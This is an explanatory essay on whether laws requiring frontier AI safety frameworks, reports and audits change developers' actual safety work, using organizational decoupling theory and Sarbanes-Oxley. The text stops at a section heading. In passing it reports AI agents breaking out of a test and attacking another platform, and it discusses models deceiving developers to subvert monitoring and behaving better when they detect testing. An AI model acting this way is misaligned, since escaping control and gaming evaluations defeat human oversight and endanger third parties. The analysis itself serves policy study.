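# Would mandated AI risk programs change the safety work inside AI companies?

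## What the mandates require and what decoupling would mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to produce these frameworks, along with risk assessments and incident reports. Bills in Congress and the California legislature would go further. Some would place government evaluators inside the companies, and one would require official permission to release a model.

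A company can have a mandated risk program without doing anything differently. Suppose a developer's executives decide in January to launch a new model on March 10. They sign customers and book the announcement. The law requires the company to publish a catastrophic risk report by launch day. The safety team finishes its tests on March 6, writes the report over the weekend, and posts it on the morning of the launch. Everything in the report is true, but nobody who chose the launch date had read it, and no result in it could have changed the date.

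Since the 1970s, organizational sociologists have studied decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal program and what the organization does or achieves. Coupling means that the program changes decisions and work. Whether a mandate produces coupling or decoupling may depend a good deal on the kind of mandate.

### Disclosure, audits and licensing

A disclosure duty requires a developer to give written information to the public or an agency. An audit duty adds an outsider who checks whether the developer did what it wrote. A licensing rule requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing certain models.

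Several current bills include a power to block, which differs from licensing when the regulator does nothing. A developer that needs a license has to wait for an answer, while one that faces only a power to block may go ahead until an official stops it. Under a power to block, the government therefore has to act in time and with enough evidence.

Nearly all current AI risk mandates are disclosure laws, a form of management-based regulation in which firms plan and manage their own risks and the state prescribes neither a technology nor a result. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, that writing rules too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. In their account, companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices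 but makes them disclose the evidence, which it uses to check their claims and write better rules later.

Critics doubt that companies will choose well when nobody can overrule them. In a September letter, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked the Senate for government-set safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that transparency without binding standards "will continue to fall short." Singer and colleagues also want stronger verification. The two camps disagree mostly about whether the state should wait for the evidence that disclosure is supposed to produce.

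### What the enacted laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the model for the other American statutes. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

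A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the measures the company takes when a model crosses one, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute sets no threshold and specifies no test. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject and then comply with its own description.

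This makes a company's promises enforceable, so their wording matters a great deal. If the invented developer had promised in its framework to finish testing before executives chose a date, its conduct in March would be a violation, but if it had promised only to take test results into account, it would probably have complied. A framework has to address the point somehow, because one of the ten subjects is the review of assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, but the law doesn't specify how firm the commitment must be.

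The release report is due "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so a developer can publish it at launch. It must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

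Deployment means making a model available to outsiders, so a company may use a new model internally for months before it must publish a report. During that period, it sends confidential summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. An incident in which nobody gets hurt can still qualify if the model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for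 sharing models. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a document from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. The assemblymember is promoting a bill to lower that threshold, so her office has an interest in making this claim, but the statutory text supports it.

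Only the state Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules. Critics have already alleged breaches.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, follows the same template. So does Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely match those of both earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But incident reports are due sooner than in California, within 72 hours according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

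The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says has "no analog in California or New York law." Accounts differ on what the auditor will examine. DLA Piper (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describe audits of AI models, while Latham & Watkins and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit of the developer's compliance. A compliance auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without judging whether the tests were good. The developer also retains the auditor, which ordinarily means that it chooses and pays the auditing firm.

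The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue floor. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its safety and security chapter gives the details. Signatories undertake to write a framework, give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and bring in independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when they can find no qualified ones. They also undertake to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they have set in advance, which SB 53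 does not require. The company still makes this judgment itself, but it cannot skip it as the invented developer did.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Most duties start January 2027, audits January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
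| Who must comply in full | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Nearly the same group | Nearly the same group | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they write | Public framework; report with each release | Much the same | Much the same | Framework and model report, both for the AI Office |
| What they test | Catastrophic risk, by their own methods | Much the same | Much the same | Systemic risk, including adversarial tests |
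| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity |
| Outside checker | None required | None required | Annual auditor, whom the developer retains | Evaluators whom the developer engages; the Commission can also evaluate |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
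| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

It is early to judge these laws by their results. The Illinois law does not require developers to undergo audits until 2028, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the framework requirement in the later of the law's two stages as well. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

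### Proposals closer to licensing

Three federal bills, none of them law, would let the government regulate individual AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and would let states keep stronger laws of their own.

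Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only true licensing bill of the three, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would let a regulator stop a model but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists the act's main parts as mandatory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate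 danger. Maloy promised "an outside set of eyes to check" the companies' work. The sponsors did not say in the announcement who would pay for it.

In all three bills, the regulator runs the evaluation regime, so companies would no longer choose who evaluates them. The White House is leaving that choice to developers for now. Hashim and colleagues reported that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

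Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a leaked version much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

That criticism applies only if the government can already prevent a release, as some observers think it can. They argue that the United States has de facto licensing, citing the export controls that the government placed on Anthropic models in June 2026. Export-control law forbids sending a listed item abroad without a government license. A company that sells access to a model over the internet has customers abroad, so it can in practice need an export license to release the model. Hashim and colleagues take a similar view of current policy, writing that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's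 approach.

Export licensing is a good comparison for the power to stop a model, but a much weaker one for safety work. Officials deciding on an export license mainly consider who may receive a technology and what the recipient could do with it. They can grant or refuse a license without asking whether the developer tested the model properly, and a developer seeking a license learns little about what it should have done differently.

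California's proposals reach further into the companies. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a means of emergency shutdown. In September 2026, after the summer's break-outs, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require both, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). Two laws he signed that year set standards for outside evaluators but did not require any company to use one.

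Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would require large developers, those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, to admit "embedded evaluators" assigned by the state. Every frontier developer would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it, which would close the gap in SB 53 on internal use. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident, but developers would not need its approval to launch a model. The summary from Bauer-Kahan's office does not specify who would pay the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill text, that the bill also lowers the model threshold to 10^25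 operations.

A package of Senate bills accompanied AB 1, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and mandatory plans for emergency shutdown among the package's aims. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, may be the most interesting of the new bills for the question of what happens inside companies. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the bill would cap the share of computing power that a developer may spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and impose a delay before a company could use a new model for AI research. It would govern budgets, while most mandates govern documents and procedures. The Legislature had only just received these bills at the time of writing, and any of them could change a good deal before a vote.

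### The safety work a program could reach

"Safety work" covers several activities inside a developer, and a mandate may reach some of them while leaving others untouched.

Alignment training is the part of training meant to make a model act as its developers intend, for instance by rewarding answers that human or automated graders approve. None of the American state laws prescribes any alignment training, though a developer may list it among its "mitigations." The laws give far more attention to evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and most of what a developer reports under SB 53 comes from them. A law can therefore increase testing without improving the training that determines the test results.

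Monitoring means watching models in use, for example by logging an agent's actions or running a second model that flags suspicious steps. SB 53 touches on monitoring by requiring a company to describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Security means protecting model weights and internal systems from thieves and from the models themselves. The law lists it separately among the ten subjects.

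Staffing covers how many people do this work, how much computing power they get and whether anyone has to listen to them. SB 53 requires a description of "internal governance practices" but sets no minimum. Companies that sign the European code make a firmer commitment, to give the responsible staff adequate resources, though "adequate" is open to interpretation. Finally, release decisions cover whether a model is released, when, to whom and with which restrictions. The other five kinds of work matter only if they affect these decisions.

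### Two kinds of decoupling

In policy-practice decoupling, a company has the program on paper but does not carry it out in daily work. The invented developer is an example if its framework calls for a review of test results before launch decisions. In symbolic compliance, which is closely related, a company adopts structures and documents that satisfy a rule without changing practice or risk.

Means-ends decoupling is harder to spot, because the company does everything it promised. Suppose the same developer reforms, and its executives now wait for the test results, read them, and launch only if the model passes. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use, the company will have carried out its whole program and still released a dangerous model. The incident rules in SB 53 could fail in the same way, because a company might apply the statutory definition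 perfectly and never have to report an attack on another firm.

An observer with access to the company would look for different things in each case.

| Work | Policy-practice decoupling | Means-ends decoupling | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The framework describes methods that the training team did not use on this model | Training improves test scores but not conduct in use | A failed test leads to retraining, and conduct in use improves |
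| Evaluations | Staff skip or shorten promised tests | Staff run every test, but the tests miss the danger | Results predict later behavior and prompt fixes |
| Monitoring | Alerts pile up unread | Staff read every alert, but the monitor misses the serious cases | Staff stop agents and repair faults because of alerts |
| Security | Employees work around the written controls | The controls pass inspection, and an intruder uses a route that none of them covers | Staff find and close weaknesses before an intruder does |
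| Staffing | A safety officer has a title but no time or authority | A full team spends its days on documents | Safety staff get the computing power they need and can hold up a launch |
| Release decisions | Executives fix the date before results exist | Executives wait for results that tell them little | A bad result delays, restricts or cancels a release |

Outsiders see much less. The report that the invented developer posted on March 10 could be identical to one from a company whose executives had agonized over the same results for a month. To tell the two companies apart, outsiders would need dates, internal messages, or people willing to talk. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and by protecting employees who report violations or serious dangers. But those protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing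 or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other workers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Launch delays can be misleading evidence of whether a risk program changes safety work. A company may postpone a model for commercial reasons and say it did so for safety. Another may rarely postpone a launch because its program is closely coupled to its safety work, so engineers find problems early and fix them during training.

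A company's risk program could be clearly coupled to its safety work even if the mandate changed nothing, because the company might have run the same tests and held back the same models anyway. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice. Showing that a mandate caused the coupling requires comparing the same company before and after a rule, or similar companies on either side of a legal threshold.

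## Theories of why required programs separate from practice, or do not

### Legitimacy and technical work

Sociologists first described decoupling while trying to explain why modern organizations have so many offices, programs and written procedures. The usual explanation was that large operations need formal coordination to be efficient. But field researchers kept finding organizations that survived even though people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that formal structure also serves to show outsiders that an organization is responsible.

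Their argument starts with shared beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety office. They call these beliefs "myths" because people accept them without checking whether the structures work. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings it money and protects it from blame. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement," because without them a court could call it careless.

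The structure conflicts with the work because general rules fit particular cases badly, money spent on ceremony is a pure cost, and different outsiders demand incompatible things. An organization could refuse the structure and lose legitimacy, or follow it rigidly and let the work suffer. It could also admit the mismatch or promise reform, but either would discredit its current structure. Meyer and Rowan think the stable solution is to keep the structure without making the work follow it. Managers delegate technical work to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which try to ignore information on cure rates.

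Inspection threatens this arrangement because it implies that somebody may not be acting in good faith and can turn up embarrassing facts. Organizations therefore try to limit inspection or make it ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments often go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because that is easier than checking the work. If Meyer and Rowan are right, adding an auditor does not guarantee that anyone will examine the work closely.

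A program can separate from practice without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent," and later fieldwork supports them on intent. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews. Companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. The gap sometimes emerged unintentionally where local units responded without firmwide coordination. The invented developer that posted its risk report on launch day could be such a case, with launch and safety teams that worked to separate schedules.

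Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders have trouble judging an organization's output. They observed that anyone can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. They grouped research and development units with schools.

An AI developer seems to belong in both groups. Customers can find out within a day whether a model writes working code, and they can leave if it doesn't. Hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether the same model would deceive its developer under rare conditions. So the same company might control product quality tightly and safety work loosely.

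### What closer monitoring changes

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that policy-practice decoupling declines as demands for transparency grow, because organizations find it harder to announce a policy and ignore it. But a policy that is carried out may still do no good. Where nobody can trace the link between an activity and its result, closer monitoring doesn't fix this second problem, called means-ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to make internal structures more complicated, lead to perpetual reform, and divert resources from the organization's main goals.

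The reason is partly that inspectors can verify that a test took place more easily than that it was worth running. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, built *The Audit Society* (1997) around this problem. Auditors can examine only what an organization has made auditable, which often means its records and control systems and only indirectly the work itself. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) quotes a passage in which Power treats the creation of sub-units to manage the external audit as a first sign of decoupling. A company with such a unit does hold its audits, so there is no gap between policy and practice, but the unit may have little to do with the company's core work.

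Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, goes further and argues that reducing one kind of decoupling can worsen the other. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade. In what he calls an opaque field, observers have difficulty seeing what companies do, tracing causes and measuring results. Because cheating is easy there, standard writers respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and prescribed "best practices." Compliance improves, but the writers have the same difficulty understanding the field as everyone else, and uniform rules prevent companies from adapting to facts the writers missed. A farm could therefore comply fully with a rule that works against its purpose. Fairtrade bans child labor, for instance, and critics of the scheme reported that many small farmers thought enforcement could reduce family income and with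 it the children's chances of going to school.

Wijen shows how such a trade-off could arise but does not measure how often it does. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence from inside companies, using 81 interviews and 70 documents to compare social responsibility programs at four multinationals. All four reported similar outside pressure. One mining company and a water utility investigated what was happening at each site and changed their practices accordingly. A second mining company and a tobacco company focused on making practices consistent across sites, and their programs missed their goals more often.

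This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because it rests on only four companies and on managers' and beneficiaries' perceptions of success. It is still uncomfortable for regulators, because outsiders have more trouble evaluating a company that keeps experimenting than one that does the same thing everywhere, so an auditor may prefer the less effective program.

### How companies come to define compliance

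In the theories so far, the law comes from outside companies. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies also help to make it, a process she called legal endogeneity. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) traces this process in American employment discrimination law.

The process begins with an ambiguous law, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without specifying what an employer had to do to comply. Personnel managers and employment lawyers advised employers to adopt written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, and these spread until any respectable employer had them. Managers then adapted the structures to business purposes, for example by counting differences in dress style as diversity alongside differences in race. Meanwhile, employees and their lawyers came to regard the structures as compliance. Employers' lawyers made that argument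 in court and judges began to accept it, so the structures employers had built came to define compliance with the law.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred from the mere presence of a structure that the employer had not discriminated. Deference grew over the period and was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when judges had to rule on things they could not observe, such as an employer's intent.

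*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on structures without examining them. In one of its examples, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee had to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and the company's policy did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do."

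Deference and employer victories may also be correlated because judges who already favor an employer cite its policy as a convenient reason. Krieger and colleagues controlled for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the result in the lower court, but such controls can't fully rule this out. This explanation less easily explains why judges deferred most when intent was invisible, which is the finding most relevant to AI.

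Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, argued more broadly in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that courts and prosecutors cannot easily distinguish a working corporate compliance program from a cosmetic one. American law often treats a company more leniently if it had a compliance program when an employee broke the law, so a company can earn that leniency with the cheaper, cosmetic version. The public then suffers from both weak deterrence and spending on programs that accomplish little. Krawiec also pointed to the lawyers and consultants who help fill in vague legal duties and profit from selling elaborate programs.

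*Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's book, identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. It finds all three in financial regulation. Frontier AI also meets all three. California's SB 53 shortens the process Edelman described, because a judge in an enforcement case would start from the company's own framework. The judge could easily see that the company had a testing program but would find it much harder to decide whether the program was any good.

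### Rules and principles

Edelman's and Wijen's theories imply opposite advice on how to draft a law. Legislators should write precise rules if, as Edelman argues, vague duties let companies define compliance, but they should leave companies room to adapt if, as Wijen argues, precise rules separate compliance from results.

A law can set a specific rule, such as requiring a developer to run five named tests within 30 days before release, or a broad principle, such as requiring it to take adequate steps to find dangerous capabilities. A company would have trouble faking the five tests, but it could keep running them long after they had stopped being informative. It could satisfy the principle with almost anything unless somebody had the authority and knowledge to reject its steps as inadequate. The rule therefore depends on a regulator who knows which tests work and updates the list often,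 while the principle depends on one who can judge a company's choices. Few governments have many people who can do either job, and neither way of writing the law makes up for that shortage.

Legislators could also specify results precisely and leave the methods open. The employment research that Krieger and colleagues review offers some support for this. Agreements in which federal contractors accepted goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and diversity evaluations, which did not hold anyone to a result, achieved little. But although an agency can count managers, nobody has a comparable count of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. A rule about AI safety results would therefore have to use a substitute measure, and companies would aim at that measure.

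### The case for required planning

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the main theoretical defense of these mandates in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They compared three ways to regulate. A government can prescribe a technology, which suits an industry where companies are alike and officials know what works. It can require a level of performance, which suits harms that officials can easily measure. The third way, management-based regulation, suits industries where companies differ and the harm is hard to measure. In food safety, one of their examples, a processor has to work out where contamination could enter its own plant and how to stop it.

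Coglianese and Lazer therefore see the opacity that worries Wijen as a reason to choose this kind of rule. They still expected the rule to need enforcement, and how much depends on whether the company's interests overlap with the public's. A food processor loses customers if its food poisons them, so it has its own reasons to plan well. Where interests diverge, officials must examine both the plan and how the company carries it out.

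A second defense of required programs is that they can begin to affect practice after a company adopts them. Even an office that exists for show needs staff. Some of them will believe in the work, and they acquire records, allies and a statute to cite in arguments with the product team. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this when they wrote that participants in a ceremony also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage," and ethnographers have since watched some rituals turn into actual practice. But this is far from automatic, and many employers in the research that Krieger and colleagues cite gave their compliance officers no authority to change anything.

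The fact that a company has adopted a program is a poor predictor of how the company will use it. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. For an AI developer, a better predictor might be whether the safety office controls something other people need, such as a signature required for a launch.

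### A worked calculation

To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose that real safety work costs a developer 100 and writing the documents alone costs 10. If regulators catch a paperwork-only company with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*, paperwork alone has an expected cost of 10 + *pF*. That is cheaper than the real work whenever *pF* is below 90. With a penalty of 300, paperwork alone is cheaper if the probability of being caught is below 30%.

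| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Expected cost of paperwork alone | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 40 | Paperwork alone |
| 30% | 90 | 100 | No difference |
| 50% | 150 | 160 | Real work |

With a fine of only 50, paperwork is still the cheaper option even if regulators catch every offender, because it costs 60 in total, including the fine.

Losing a license is a much bigger threat than a fine. Say the license is worth 5,000 and the detection rate is 10 percent. If regulators always revoked, the expected penalty would be 500 and the company would do the real work. But regulators may hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals, banks and government agencies use every day. If they revoke in only 1 percent of detected cases, the expected penalty falls to 5, the same as for a fine of 50 imposed in every detected case. To make the real work worthwhile for the company,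 they would have to revoke in more than 18 percent of detected cases.

Refusing permission for a new model should be easier than revoking it for an old one, since nobody depends on the new model yet. This is a reason to require approval before release. But requiring approval helps only if officials can recognize an application with nothing but paperwork behind it, and the detection rate still measures how often they can.

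The company may also benefit from the work itself. Coglianese and Lazer stressed this overlap between private and public interests. If real safety work saves the company 40 by preventing accidents and lost customers, doing only the paperwork is cheaper only when the expected penalty is below 50. If the benefit exceeds 90, the company would do the work without any law.

Suppose the company also has a third choice, which is to run every test an inspector could ask about and skip the open-ended research that might reveal new dangers. This checkable program costs 40 and brings the company no benefit of its own. If inspectors cannot distinguish it from the real program, it never draws a penalty. It then costs the company less than paperwork alone once the expected penalty for paperwork exceeds 30, which with a fine of 300 means a detection rate above 10 percent. As inspection improves, the company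 moves from paperwork to the checkable program, but no detection rate or fine makes it worth spending the full 100 on the real one. Closer monitoring has turned policy-practice decoupling into means-ends decoupling, much as Bromley and Powell would expect. For the company to do the real work, regulators would need better tests of quality, or the company would need to gain more than 60 from the work.

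Real executives rarely know the chance of detection, and many care about more than expected cost. The calculation is still useful for seeing which changes in a law could make a difference.

### When AI writes the documents and checks them

AI may change all of these costs. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) separate administrative costs, such as required paperwork, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product. They expect AI agents to take over much of both. Agents could run evaluations, attack other models to find flaws, monitor for incidents, file transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Other costs would remain. Agents cannot guard a data center in person, some tests need human participants, and software cannot shorten a six-month legal waiting period.

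O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers," mainly as a way to regulate without burdening companies too early. Under such a trigger, a rule takes effect only once an official finds that an automated tool can handle compliance cheaply and accurately. Their sample text, for a law on exporting certain model weights, would require error rates of at most 1 percent and a price of at most $10,000 per model. They acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might arrive before the tools, in which case the rule would come too late.

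The effect of AI on decoupling depends largely on which costs fall first. In the invented example, suppose AI cuts only the cost of documents, from 10 to 1. The saving from doing the paperwork alone rises from 90 to 99, so faking becomes slightly more attractive. If AI also cuts the cost of the real work to 40, the saving drops to 39, and with a penalty of 300, a detection rate of just over 13 percent is enough to make the real work cheaper. AI would not lower the cost of waiting, because a company that holds back a finished model for two months over a test result loses two months of sales however quickly an agent ran the test. Cheaper compliance could therefore lead to much more testing without making executives more willing to act on the results.

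AI could also make checking easier. A regulator with capable agents could read every log instead of a sample, which would make skipped tests hard to hide. This would help less with useless tests, because an automated auditor would face the same problem that Power described. Developers might also learn to write whatever satisfies the checker. O'Keefe and Frazier anticipate this and would deny legal protection to companies that give a compliance tool misleading information or knowingly manipulate it.

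The legal protection deserves some suspicion. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections or be presumed compliant unless a regulator shows otherwise. They also raise a stronger version, in which using the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and would block negligence suits. In Edelman's terms, legislators would be writing deference to a structure into law from the start. O'Keefe and Frazier add that regulators would need to be confident the tool achieves the intended safety results in actual use. The court in *Leopold* skipped that inquiry, and a conclusive presumption would prevent later courts from making it.

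### Predictions for an AI developer

Each account makes a different condition decisive, and each implies something that an observer inside a developer could look for.

| Account | What decides the outcome | What to expect at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Whether outsiders can judge the results of safety work | Vague safety goals, and little data on whether past tests predicted later behavior |
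| Bromley and Powell; Wijen | Whether anyone can connect required activities to safety | Under stricter monitoring, more completed tests and larger compliance teams, but no fewer failures in use |
| Power | Whether auditors examine the models or the records | A unit that handles auditors and rarely talks to the people who train models |
| Edelman; Krawiec | Who settles the meaning of vague duties | Frameworks with similar wording, which officials come to treat as the legal standard |
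| Coglianese and Lazer | Whether private and public interests overlap, and whether officials can judge a plan | Serious work on failures that drive customers away, less on rare disasters that mostly harm other people |

These theories come from studies of schools, employers, farms and factories. Frontier AI developers differ from all of these in that many of their safety researchers took the job because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Such people are more likely than an ordinary compliance officer to push a program beyond its formal terms, or to resign and talk to reporters when executives ignore it. But their conviction could also make decoupling easier, because managers in Meyer and Rowan's theory avoid looking closely partly by delegating to trusted professionals. An executive who employs a famous safety team may feel little need to read its reports.

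The industry is also very small. An agency that oversees half a dozen companies can get to know each of them, which should make detection much more likely than it is with thousands of employers. But each company also has more influence over what counts as normal practice. In California, the major developers had shaped the standard through their voluntary frameworks before the law existed.

The pace of AI development probably favors decoupling. A safety office that gains authority by accumulating staff, records and allies takes years to do so, while developers replace their models within months. By the time an auditor in Illinois finishes an annual review of how a company tested a model, the company's customers may have moved on to the next one.

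## Sarbanes-Oxley: what comparisons around exemption thresholds found

The AI laws are too new to have a record, but American accounting law has more than twenty years of one. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made public companies assess and report on their internal controls, the procedures that keep financial records accurate and assets safe. Congress and regulators later exempted many smaller companies from parts of the Act, which allowed economists to compare companies subject to those parts with similar companies that were exempt.

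### What the Act required

Under Section 302 of the Act, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that its filings contain no material misstatements and that they have evaluated its controls. They must also certify that they have reported any serious flaws to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts.

Section 404(a) requires management to publish a yearly assessment of whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. Management cannot call the controls effective if it knows of a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected. Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and give a formal opinion, called an attestation.

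Section 404 does not prescribe any controls. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, points out that a 1977 law already required public companies to have controls that gave "reasonable assurances" of accurate records. The 2002 Act did not change that standard. Suppose one employee at a company both approves suppliers' invoices and pays them, so nobody else would notice a false one. If this is a material weakness, section 404 makes the company disclose it but does not make the company hire a second employee. Congress relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to get companies to fix such weaknesses.

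The Act also changed who oversees auditors. They had largely regulated themselves, under a part-time board that audit firms dominated. Congress replaced that board with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's five directors, only two of whom are auditors. The PCAOB charges fees to public companies and audit firms, so it does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget. When Coates and Srinivasan wrote, it had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million.

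Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Sarbanes-Oxley moved those decisions from management to the audit committee. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Non-audit fees fell from almost 51 percent of what audit clients paid their auditors in 2002 to about 21 percent in 2005, although most of the big firms had begun to spin off their consulting businesses before the Act.

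### How the rules loosened

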